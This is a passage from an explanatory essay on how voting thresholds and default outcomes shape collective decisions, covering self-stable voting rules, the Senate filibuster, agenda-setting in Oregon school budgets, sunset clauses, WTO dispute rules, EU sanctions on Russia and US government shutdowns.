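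This supports protecting particular promises more than it supports protecting existing policy in general. *A Pluralist Account of Deference and Legitimate Expectations* argues that officials should need a stronger justification to break an assurance to a particular person than to change a general policy. The trader has such an assurance, but E does not, because allowing cars through the square was never a promise to keep allowing them.

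## Voting on the voting rule

A four-fifths rule would not protect the kiosk trader if three councillors could first vote to abolish it. The voting rule in force is itself a default, because it stays until the group agrees on another, so the number of votes needed to change it matters.

California once required a two-thirds vote for school bonds and taxes, but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 percent. It passed with 53.4 percent of the vote, less than either threshold. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call this kind of arrangement inherently unstable.

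The tactic works only if changing the rule is easier than winning under it. Suppose the council needs four votes both to close the square and to change its voting rule. Three members who want the closure gain nothing by proposing a lower threshold, because the two who would block the closure can also block the rule change.

### Self-stable rules

Barbera and Jackson therefore consider votes on the rule held before members know what proposals will come up. Each member has some probability of favoring a future proposal, independently of the others. As in Rae's model, members want outcomes to match their votes as often as possible. Unlike Rae's newcomer, who knows nothing about her future position, these members know how often they are likely to want change compared with their colleagues. The probabilities determine each member's chance of getting her way under every threshold, and so which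 threshold she prefers.

A threshold of *s* votes is self-stable if there is no other threshold that *s* or more members would prefer. Under such a rule, any proposal to replace the rule itself would fail.

In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, a group has six reformers, who each favor 99 percent of proposals, and four traditionalists, who each favor 1 percent. The reformers' ideal threshold is four votes. If a proposal has exactly four supporters, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has nearly a two-thirds chance of being one of them and would want the proposal to pass. With only three supporters, her chance is just under one half, so she would want it to fail. By the same reasoning, the traditionalists' ideal threshold is eight.

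A simple majority here is six votes, so the six reformers have just enough to lower the threshold to four. They want to lower it because a single defection from their side would usually sink a proposal under majority rule. But once four votes are enough, the traditionalists can raise the threshold to eight, and the reformers cannot lower it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

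By changing the rule, the reformers have gone from nearly always winning to nearly always losing. If they had looked ahead, they would presumably have kept majority rule. The definition of self-stability doesn't account for this, because it depends only on whether members prefer one rule to another, not on what the new rule might lead to.

If all members are equally likely to favor change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule, even if each expects to oppose 99 percent of proposals. This is because, as in the Rae–Taylor proof, each member is more likely to be on the larger side however the votes divide. In this model, caution leads members to want a high threshold only if they are more cautious than their colleagues.

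### A council with no stable rule

Some groups have no self-stable rule at all. In Barbera and Jackson's example with five voters, A, B and C each have a 50 percent chance of favoring a proposal, D has a 37.5 percent chance and E has an 18.75 percent chance. Their chances of getting their way are as follows:

| Votes needed | A, B and C | D | E | Who can replace the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% | All five, with 2 |
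| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% | D and E, with 3 |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% | A, B and C, with 2 |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% | A, B, C and D, with 3 |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% | All five, with 4 |

The council could keep switching forever between requiring two votes and requiring three. But A, B and C gain only about 0.2 percentage points by abandoning majority rule, so they would probably not bother if changing the rule took any effort.

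Barbera and Jackson's own results suggest that using one rule both for ordinary business and for changing the rule carries limited danger, although they call it "dangerously simplistic". A group with only two types of member always has a self-stable rule, and fewer than half of all possible groups lack one. The problem disappears if a group refuses to consider thresholds below a majority, as most real groups would. On this council, simple majority would then be self-stable, because only E would want to raise the threshold.

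But voters may still abandon majority rule even when low thresholds are excluded. Suppose D and E are instead unusually keen on change, with chances of 62.5 and 81.25 percent. A, B and C now slightly prefer a threshold of four to one of three, and under simple majority they can adopt it. Returning to three would then take four votes, and only D and E favor it. So a bare majority can adopt a supermajority rule that a later bare majority cannot repeal.

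### A higher threshold for changing the rule

Many constitutions entrench their voting rules, making them harder to change than ordinary laws. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing the rule, is self-stable in every group. Their proof uses the Rae–Taylor result that simple majority maximizes the sum of members' chances of getting their way. Any change to the threshold that helps some members therefore hurts others, who can veto it.

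Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the voting rule does not always prevent a group from adopting a threshold below a majority. In a group of 16 with 11 reformers and five traditionalists, all the reformers want such a threshold, and their 11 votes, just over two thirds, are enough to adopt it.

Unanimity, however, can entrench bad rules as well as good ones. If the original council needed unanimity to change its rule, it would keep whichever threshold it started with, whether two, three or four. Under the four-fifths rule, E gets her way 82 percent of the time, and she alone could block a return to simple majority, even though the other four prefer it. Rae's objection to unanimity applies here too, because E can impose the existing voting rule on the others.

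In a 2002 draft, Barbera and Jackson described self-stability as "a desirable property of voting rules". In the 2003 version, they write that they aim to say only which constitutions can survive, not which are better. The later position is easier to defend. In the group of ten, a typical proposal has six supporters and four opponents. The two self-stable rules would block it, which satisfies two fewer people than majority rule would. A lasting rule does help people plan, but it may last only because those who want to change it lack the votes.

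### What people choose before they know their stakes

The model assumes that people can work out which threshold suits them. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* with 130 participants who voted in groups of five. For each of 21 sets of possible gains and losses from a project, participants chose how many votes the project should need to pass, before learning what they themselves would gain or lose. Three of the sets then went to a real vote, under a threshold that a randomly chosen group member had suggested.

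In one set, each person had a two-thirds chance of gaining €1.50 and a one-third chance of losing €4. The loss is about 2.7 times as large as the gain, so the earlier formula for unequal harm gives a best threshold of four votes.

| Best threshold | Share who chose it | Average choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 35% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 24% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 48% | 3.9 |

Participants adjusted the threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. If everyone then voted in her own interest, their choices would have secured 63 percent of the possible gains, which is better than using simple majority every time. In a later version of the paper, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2023) report no significant bias toward majority rule or toward rules that preserve the status quo, and attribute much of the loss to a small group of participants.

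One mistake is a problem for the theory of self-stability. When the possible gain and loss were both €2.50, the best threshold was three, regardless of the chance of losing. But according to an early draft, *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (2017), the average threshold chosen was 2.4 when that chance was one third and 3.7 when it was two thirds. A group whose members all expect to dislike most proposals may therefore vote to abandon majority rule, even though the theory implies they should keep it.

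Engelmann and Grüner (2017), in *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, found that even people who already know their stakes can choose rules that work against them because they care about the group's total gain.

### The Senate's 60-vote rule

The filibuster resembles California's old rule for school bonds, because abolishing it takes fewer senators than overcoming it. As of December 2026, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. Formally changing the Senate's rules takes two thirds, but a simple majority can set a new precedent for how the rules apply, a step known as the nuclear option. According to Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, Democrats used it in 2013 to remove the 60-vote threshold for most presidential nominees, and Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. On December 3, 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 36 to end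 debate on whether to consider a group of nominations together, which would not have been enough votes to end debate on most bills (Yeas & Nays, *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session*, 2026).

The threshold for bills has survived because no majority has been willing to remove it. In January 2022, 48 senators voted to weaken it for a voting rights bill, but two Democrats sided with the Republicans. In 2026, President Trump pressed Republican senators to abolish it, and their leader, John Thune, repeatedly said he did not have the votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, enough to abolish the filibuster but not to overcome one. They are divided over what to do, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*

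Senators have a reason to keep the rule because they may soon be in the minority themselves. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, called a rules change "a double-edged sword". Democrats also have little to gain from abolishing the rule for now, because Trump can veto their bills until January 2029.

This partly answers the complaint that the filibuster lets a minority impose the default. Forty-one senators can block a bill, but only because at least half the Senate lets them keep that power. The answer is weaker for the 48 senators who voted for the change in 2022, and for voters who want the bills the filibuster stops.

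A more modest reform may be harder to pass. Senators Jeff Merkley and Steve Daines have proposed keeping the 60-vote threshold but cutting floor time from 30 hours to 12 after a successful vote to end debate. Their package, which would also let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority, needs 67 votes.

### Why international bodies keep unanimity

A council can put up barriers in the square even if E objects, but international organizations often cannot force a government to carry out a decision it voted against. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, argue that this is why many such organizations use unanimity. When all members want to act, they need only coordinate, whereas majority rule works only if the outvoted members comply.

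Suppose a project works only if two countries both take part. It is worth 10 to each, and taking part costs a country either 5 or 12 (Maggi and Morelli's example, with the figures multiplied by ten). If one country's cost is 5 and the other's is 12, going ahead leaves the first 5 better off and the second 2 worse off. The total gain is 3, so on average both do better if either can commit the other.

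But the reluctant country can avoid its loss by refusing to take part. Suppose that each cost is equally likely for each country and that a refusal would end their cooperation for good. Under this rule, a country gains an average of 2 per decision, so it has reason to accept a loss of 2 now only if it expects at least one more decision on average. Under unanimity, it gains an average of only 1.25 per decision but never has to act against its own interests.

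In larger organizations, the best enforceable rule is usually some form of majority rule if members care enough about future cooperation, and unanimity if they don't. Maggi and Morelli predict that majority rule will be more common where governments are stable, decisions are frequent and members tend to agree. An organization may also use majority rule for minor issues and unanimity for important ones, where the temptation to defect is greater. As organizations admit new members, they may switch from unanimity to majority rule, but in the model they never switch back.

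This is a better defense of unanimity than the claim that it is neutral, but it applies only where compliance is voluntary. Maggi and Morelli also assume that members choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. Real governments often know which vetoes are useful to them, so unanimity may last even where majority rule would be enforceable.

The European Union's rules make unanimity hard to abandon. Barbera and Jackson quote a clause from the EU's 2003 draft constitution that would have let national leaders move a policy area from unanimity to qualified majority voting, the EU's form of supermajority rule, but only by a unanimous decision. That constitution never took effect, though the treaties now in force contain similar clauses. Any one of the 27 governments can therefore block such a change, and the government that finds the veto most useful has the least reason to give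 it up.

The foreign policy veto was still in place in September 2026, when 11 EU countries, including France and Germany, called for limits on it. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, they wanted to explore using qualified majority voting more often and examine what the existing treaties allow. They also proposed more constructive abstention, which avoids the problem because governments can use it without giving up their vetoes.

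Some of the EU's vetoes are less well protected. Members can block a candidate country at many points during its membership talks, but BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* points out that the treaties do not require unanimity at the intermediate stages. That requirement comes from each candidate's negotiating framework, so governments could drop it without changing the treaties.

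## How the default shapes outcomes even under majority rule

Simple majority rule protects the default only in a tie. The default still has some influence over the result, because a majority can choose only among the proposals that reach a vote, and because its members think about what will happen afterward.

### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

Suppose the council is setting the yearly parks budget. In thousands of pounds, A wants 85, B 95, C 100, D 110 and E 130. Each prefers whichever of two figures is nearer to her own. If the council does not agree, the budget is 80.

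If any member can propose any figure, and voting continues until no proposal can win, simple majority rule leads to 100 whatever the default. C, D and E prefer 100 to anything lower, and A, B and C prefer it to anything higher. Under unanimity, any default from 85 to 130 would stay, because A would block any increase and E would block any cut.

Majority rule can therefore cancel out the default, but only if members are free to make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model a vote in which one person, such as a school superintendent, has agenda power, meaning that they decide which proposals come to a vote. The proposer wants the largest possible budget, and may sincerely believe that the service needs more money. They know what every voter wants and make one offer. If the voters reject it, they get the default.

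Suppose a parks manager is in this position. C's ideal is 20 above the default, so C will accept anything up to 20 above that ideal, which is 120. Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter who is indifferent votes yes. In general, a member whose ideal is *x* accepts an increase to any level up to 2*x* − *d*, where *d* is the default. The limits for A to E are 90, 110, 120, 140 and 180. Under majority rule the manager needs three votes and can get 120. Under unanimity she also needs A's vote, so she can get only 90.

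If the default falls to 40, the limits rise to 130, 150, 160, 180 and 220. The manager can then get 160 under majority rule and 130 under unanimity.

| Default | Majority, open proposals | Majority, one offer | Unanimity, one offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 160 | 130 |
| 80 | 100 | 120 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Lowering the default from 80 to 40 adds 40 to the budget under either rule. All five members would rather spend 130 than 160, but 160 passes by three votes to two because the only alternative on the ballot is the default of 40.

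Romer and Rosenthal prove that while the default is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes, and may increase it. Requiring officials to get voters' approval for more of their spending can therefore leave voters with less control over it. A manager who can spend 80 without a vote ends up with 120, but if she needed a vote for every pound, so that the default was zero, she could get 200.

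The same reasoning applies to a department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will pay more for a new bridge when the old one is in worse condition, even if the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. A department with agenda power may therefore have little reason to maintain the old bridge.

Unanimity restrains the manager more than majority rule does, but it would also restrain a proposer who wanted to save money. With a default of 120, a proposer who wanted the smallest possible budget could get 80 under majority rule, while under unanimity E would veto any cut. Majority rule takes power away from the members who like the default, but some of that power can go to the proposer instead of the member in the middle.

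The assumption of a single offer is strong. If C expects the manager to propose a lower figure later, she can reject 160 and wait.

### School budgets in Oregon

School districts in Oregon provided a good test of the model. Officials proposed a budget, and voters accepted or rejected it by simple majority. The default came from a formula in state law, which roughly took a base related to the district's 1916 spending and added 6 percent a year, so that by 1971 the base had grown almost 25-fold. Some districts had a high default and others had a default of zero, for reasons that had little to do with their current needs. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year. In several cases voters had refused and schools had shut.

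*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal 1982) studied 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. It estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher where the default was just below that level than where it was just above. This fits the model, since a voter who fears that the schools will close has more reason to accept a large budget.

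Voters also seem to have misjudged the default. Districts received an average of $229 per student in state aid whatever the result, but people voted almost as if this money did not exist. If they had taken it into account, nearly every district would have been above the $211 level. A proposer can therefore benefit when voters wrongly believe that the default is bad.

Other results fit less well. A proposer who knew exactly what voters wanted would never lose, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. Another 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and four needed four. Voters also gained little by waiting for a better offer. Of the 42 districts where the first proposal failed, 19 proposed the same amount or more the next time, and only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. Ladha and colleagues suggest that a defeat made closure seem more likely, so more supporters turned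 out and some opponents changed their minds.

Their estimates allow for differences in income and tax costs, but districts with low defaults may have differed in other ways too. A change in the law provides a better test. In May 1987, Oregonians voted 223,417 to 178,839 to let districts keep levying the last amount voters approved, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. This made rejecting a budget much safer. By late September, 37 districts had fallen back on this "safety net" after voters turned down their proposals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987).

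Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net, which lasted until 1990, sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

The size of the effect also depends on what the proposer wants. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) examined 544 districts in New York State. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximizing proposer, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

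### Reforms that people would like only after trying them

The default can also win because voters know more about it. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty of them know that they will gain 1 unit each. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 1 and forty will lose 1, but nobody knows who will be in which group. Each of the sixty expects

(20 × 1 − 40 × 1)/60 = −1/3,

so all sixty vote no and the reform fails. If everyone had known her own result, it would have passed by sixty votes to forty, with a total gain of 20.

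The example is based on one that Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) use in *Resistance to Reform* to explain why governments often reject policies that would make most people better off. The voters are rational, do not mind risk, and know exactly how many people will gain. The reform fails only because they do not know which people will gain.

A trial period would not win over the sixty. They can predict that after the trial sixty people will want to keep the reform, so a vote for the trial is in effect a vote for the reform. A side payment might work. If each of the forty certain winners paid 0.6 in advance, each of the others would receive 0.4, more than she expects to lose. Fernandez and Rodrik set such payments aside because they are usually unavailable. A promise to compensate the losers later would be less convincing, since the sixty people who gained from the reform could vote to stop paying.

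Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In a version of Fernandez and Rodrik's second example with rounder numbers, ten people know they will gain 9 each. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 9 and seventy will lose 2. Each of the ninety expects to gain about 0.44, so the reform passes unanimously. Seventy people then discover they have lost and can vote to repeal it.

Mistakenly adopting a reform is easier to correct than mistakenly rejecting one. People who adopt a reform find out how it affects them, but people who reject one don't, so they will probably reject it again. Over many votes, this favors the status quo, but not necessarily good policy. The seventy voters, for example, repeal a reform that had brought a total gain of 130.

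Fernandez and Rodrik think their argument explains why business owners opposed trade reforms and later became their strongest defenders. Authoritarian governments opened up the economies of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, all despite this opposition. Before the reforms, it was hard to tell which firms would do well. These cases fit the theory, but they do not show how a majority would have voted.

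A 2004 comment on the paper, also called *Resistance to Reform*, questions whether the bias is real. Once a reform passes, people have a reason to move into the activities it benefits, and those who move will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information at the start. Reforms that pass under uncertainty may therefore survive more often than Fernandez and Rodrik suggest. This argument doesn't apply to reforms that voters reject, because those give nobody a reason to move.

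### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

In most legislatures, a law stays in force until someone changes it, so each decision also sets the next default. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that this can make people vote against changes they would accept if the changes lasted only one period.

The main example is public spending. In a recession, both liberals and conservatives may want to spend more, and in a boom both may want to spend less. In normal times they disagree. Suppose conservatives would gain 2 units from higher spending during this year's recession, but lose 1.5 units in each of the two normal years that follow. If the liberals can veto a return to lower spending, the conservatives expect to lose 1 unit overall, so they vote against the increase. In a boom, the liberals have the same kind of reason to oppose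 cuts.

The model has two players who must both agree to any change. Their preferences change from period to period, but one player always favors a particular option more than the other player does. In one numerical example, their real preferences conflict 34 percent of the time, while their votes conflict 77 percent. If the default stayed the same whatever they decided, they would vote according to their real preferences.

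The more often the players disagree, the longer each default lasts. This gives them more reason to fight over the default, so they disagree even more often. In the published version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) find that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

Under a single simple majority vote between two options, with no ties, members have no reason to distort their votes to protect a default. Next year's majority will get what it wants whichever option it inherits, so the neutrality of majority rule has a practical benefit that lasts beyond one vote. Members do distort their votes under rules that require more than a simple majority, which Loeper and Dziuda (2014) call inclusive rules in *Voting Rules in a Changing Environment*, and policy responds less to changing circumstances.

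But few governments make laws by a single majority vote. A bill may need approval from two chambers and a president, and a court may review it afterward. Even if each chamber decides by simple majority, neither can change the law without the other, so their members have the same reason to worry about the next default as the two players in the model. A country can therefore use majority rule at every stage and still have something close to a consent rule overall.

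Attempts to favor one option can also backfire. In another of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, three members repeatedly choose between two options, such as high and low spending. Under simple majority, high spending is in force 69 percent of the time. If members ignored the future, a rule that still required two votes for a cut but all three to raise spending again would lower that share to 55 percent. But the middle member usually prefers high spending and knows that one colleague could stop her from restoring it. She therefore almost never agrees to a cut, and high spending is in force more than 99.9 percent of the time.

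Making the first proposal is especially valuable when each decision becomes the next default. Bucovetsky (2003), in *The optimal majority with an endogenous status quo*, finds that if changes require more than half the votes and members think ahead, the first policy anyone proposes is never defeated, so the outcome depends on who proposes first. If members' views are spread symmetrically, a higher voting threshold makes the possible outcomes more varied without changing their average.

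### Neutrality and the choice of options

These results are consistent with May's theorem. Simple majority rule is neutral between 160 and 40, but neutrality applies only to a single vote between two options. It does not restrict how the manager chose 160 or require that 100 be on the ballot.

The order of votes can matter in the same way, even without a default. In the council's choice between a fountain, a bandstand and a playground, each project would lose to one of the others. Suppose the chair pairs two projects and then puts the winner against the third. If the fountain and the bandstand go first, the fountain wins and then loses to the playground. If members vote for what they really prefer, whichever project is left out of the first round wins, so the chair can choose the result even though every vote is neutral.

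Letting members propose whatever they like would solve the problem for the parks budget but not for the grant, because of the majority cycle. Romer and Rosenthal credit a controlled agenda with always producing a decision. A group may therefore have to give someone agenda power, and then it matters who that person is and what happens if the members reject her proposal.

In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, majority rule is also neutral, but the default wins because people can learn a reform's effects only by living under it. Requiring unanimity would not help, since the forty people who lose from the reform would veto it even if everyone knew the results beforehand.

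Majority rule therefore treats options alike only in the sense that it adds no bias of its own. It does not remove bias that comes from the agenda, from what voters know or from other bodies that must approve a change. A council facing the parks manager may gain more from the right to amend her proposal than from a veto. With a default of 40, replacing majority rule with unanimity would cut the budget from 160 to 130, while keeping majority rule and letting any member propose a different figure would cut it to 100.

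## Sunset clauses, automatic renewal and reversed consensus

A group can keep a demanding voting rule and still change what happens when its members fail to agree. The permit for the town's Saturday market lapses every December, so supporters need enough votes to renew it. If the permit instead lasted until the council canceled it, opponents would need enough votes to do so. The table shows how many of the council's five members must support the market for it to continue.

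| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Permit continues until canceled | Permit lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Under simple majority, an expiry date makes no difference if everyone votes. Under unanimity, one supporter can keep a permanent market open by blocking its repeal, and one opponent can end a temporary market by blocking its renewal. The higher the voting threshold, therefore, the more expiry helps an arrangement's opponents and automatic continuation helps its supporters.

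### Trade rulings that only unanimity can stop

Before 1995, governments settled trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A panel of experts heard each complaint, but its report took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objected. As a member, the losing state could block the report by objecting.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over from GATT in 1995 and kept the consensus rule. Article 2.4 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding requires the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, to decide by consensus. A few important steps, however, now go ahead unless the members agree by consensus to stop them. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists these steps: setting up a panel (Article 6.1), adopting a panel's report (16.4), adopting a report on appeal (17.14), and letting the winner retaliate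 if the loser does not comply (22.6). A ruling fails only if everyone rejects it, including the state that won. *Dispute settlement* textbooks call this "negative consensus", and *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* treats it as the great difference from GATT.

The reform moved the veto from the losing side to the winning side. It also gave more power to the people who write the rulings, because a ruling now stands even if most members think it is wrong. The United States objects to this power. It argues that the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, citing 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

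The United States can act on its objection because appointments to the Appellate Body still need an ordinary consensus. It has blocked them for years, and the last judge's term ended in 2020. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that at a meeting on November 24, 2026, the United States refused again when 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time. At the same meeting, it objected to Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs. That objection can only delay the panel, because under Article 6.1 a second request succeeds unless everyone, including Brazil, agrees to reject it.

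Although the default for rulings was reversed, a single state can still veto appointments to the appeals court, and this has partly restored the old veto over rulings. Members do not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can delay a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, but the agreement binds only those who join.

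### EU sanctions on Russia

The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia, first imposed in 2014, expire unless they are renewed. For years they ran for six months at a time, and every member government had to agree to renew them. In January 2025, Hungary held up a renewal until the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. Two months later it got several people removed from a separate sanctions list that was also about to expire. Hungary could bargain this way because it minded a lapse less than the other governments did.

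The sanctions also froze about €210 billion in Russian central bank assets, according to a Reuters figure cited in NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025). In late 2025, EU governments were considering using the money to finance a loan to Ukraine. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that these governments feared a veto at the next renewal would force them to return the assets to Russia.

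On December 12, 2025, the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 governments vote, adopted a separate ban on transferring the assets. The Council relied on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers emergency economic measures and requires only a qualified majority. A qualified majority is normally 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

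The ban, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), has no renewal date. Under Article 6, it should end when three conditions hold:

- Russia has stopped its war against Ukraine.
- Russia has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy.

The Council would then wind the ban down, on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission must review the regulation every year, with the first review due by December 31, 2026, but the ban does not lapse if the review is late or critical. A government that wants to release the assets now needs a Commission proposal and a qualified majority, whereas before it needed only its own vote.

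The main legal objection is that the freeze is really foreign policy, for which the treaties generally require unanimity. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues on this ground that the Council exceeded its powers. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, calls the measure a "legal workaround" and warns of legal challenges.

The regulation's preamble justifies it on economic grounds, stating that returning the money would help Russia pay for sabotage and other attacks on EU countries, prolong the war, and force governments to spend more on supporting Ukraine. It also cites the war's past effects, including growth in 2022–23 that was 1.9 percentage points below forecast in the median member state. These costs are real, but most large foreign policy decisions have economic effects. If such effects are enough to justify using Article 122, the other governments can bypass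 a veto whenever they can plausibly declare an economic emergency.

The Bank of Russia sued in February 2026. According to Kyiv Post's *Bank of Russia Challenges EU Sovereign Asset Freeze in EU Court*, the bank argues that the ban violates property rights and sovereign immunity, and that a qualified majority was not enough to adopt it. In October, the court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part in the case, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026).

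In September, Hungary lost a case in which Viktor Orbán's former government had complained that the EU bypassed its veto when it spent interest from the assets on military aid, according to hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine*. The ruling does not settle whether the Council could use Article 122, because it concerned a different decision.

The older sanctions still need unanimous renewal. In June 2026, EU leaders agreed to extend them for 12 months instead of six, and a Council of the European Union (2026) decision set the new expiry date at July 31, 2027. The longer term halves how often a government can demand something for its vote. *Outcome of the European Council meeting, 18‑19 June 2026* (Drachenberg, Papunen and Zamponi, 2026) reports that at the same summit all 27 governments adopted joint conclusions on Ukraine for the first time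 since March 2025. If the court annuls the December regulation, the freeze will again depend on unanimous renewal of the older sanctions.

### American spending that stops and spending that continues

The United States uses both defaults in its federal budget. Programs such as Social Security and Medicare are funded by mandatory spending, which continues until Congress changes the law. Most government agencies depend on discretionary spending, which Congress must approve each year.

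Until 1980, most agencies kept working through short lapses in discretionary funding. That year, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti concluded that the law required them to stop. His opinion made failure to agree on funding much more disruptive, although Congress had not voted for the change.

The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, lasted 43 days, then the longest on record. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed 60 votes to advance a funding bill. Democrats withheld their votes to demand an extension of health insurance subsidies due to expire at the end of the year. Hundreds of thousands of federal employees went without pay, while Social Security payments continued. The shutdown ended after eight members of the Democratic caucus voted with Republicans in return for concessions that included a promise of a later vote on the subsidies. In December, the Senate voted 51 to 48 in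 favor of extending them, short of the 60 votes needed, and the subsidies expired.

By default, the shutdown would continue and the subsidies would expire. Both parties disliked the shutdown, so each could hope that the other would give in first. But opponents of the subsidies were content to let them expire, so they only had to wait. If the subsidies had been permanent, the 51 senators who voted to extend them could easily have blocked a repeal.

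Funding lapsed again for part of the government from January 31 to February 3, 2026, and for the Department of Homeland Security on February 14. Democrats wanted new limits on immigration enforcement, but the enforcement agencies could draw on money from a 2025 law. The department's lapse therefore put less pressure on those agencies than on others in the department.

The economists Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan compare the two defaults in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*. In their model, two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good, which benefits both, and payments to each party. To see why the default matters, suppose the budget is 100, and the party in power proposes how much to spend on parks and keeps the rest.

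| Spending on parks | Value of parks to each party | Total for party in power | Total for other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 |

If the parks get nothing without a new agreement, the other party will accept spending of 40, because that gives it 50 rather than nothing. If spending is already 80 and continues automatically, the other party will refuse a cut to 40 unless it receives 30 in compensation. The party in power would get 80 after paying that compensation but gets 100 if spending stays at 80, so it leaves spending unchanged.

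A party that is in power half the time averages 80 when funding expires and 90 when it continues, so both parties would choose automatic funding if they did not yet know who would govern. A party that expected to govern permanently would prefer expiry, since it would get 110 instead of 100. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan similarly find that mandatory programs lead to more spending on the public good. Judged in advance, both parties are better off with these programs if they care enough about the future, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart.

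The last two conditions are hard to meet in a polarized country. The example also assumes that the parks stay valuable. If people stopped using them, the same veto would preserve their funding. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) model a public good whose value changes over time. They find that relying only on mandatory or only on discretionary spending is typically inefficient, and that more flexible arrangements, including sunset provisions, can do better.

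One proposal for ending shutdowns is to continue last year's funding automatically whenever Congress misses the deadline. This would protect employees and the public, but it would favor whichever side preferred last year's budget. Inflation would shrink the frozen budget in real terms, which would suit people who wanted cuts. North Carolina has automatic funding of this kind, and it never passed a full budget for 2019–21 after the governor vetoed the legislature's version. Agencies stayed open, so neither side had much reason to hurry.

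### The case for and against sunset clauses

Sunset clauses are older and more common than shutdown disputes might suggest. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that the vast majority of laws Congress passes contain clauses limiting their duration. Gersen finds temporary laws particularly useful for newly recognized risks, because legislators can act quickly and decide again when they know more.

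Expiry can force a review that would otherwise never happen. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers, some of them temporary. Several lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress restored them in a law that also ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Supporters of the old program could not preserve it by blocking reform, because without a new law the program would have ended.

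Regular expiry could also counter drift in a law's effects. *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a proposal by the legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker that Congress reauthorize major statutes at regular intervals so that agencies do not have to stretch old laws to fit new problems.

Under a supermajority rule, sunset clauses reverse the advantage that existing laws have, although their defenders also say that they remove it. Suppose repeal and renewal both require 60 of 100 senators. A law with 41 to 59 supporters then survives if it is permanent and expires if it is temporary. The objection that 41 senators can keep an unpopular law therefore also applies to sunset clauses, which let 41 senators end a popular one.

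Disagreement over details can end a law that large majorities of legislators want in some form. In 2020, the House voted 278 to 136 and the Senate 80 to 16 to renew three surveillance powers, but the two chambers never agreed on the same text, so the powers stayed expired.

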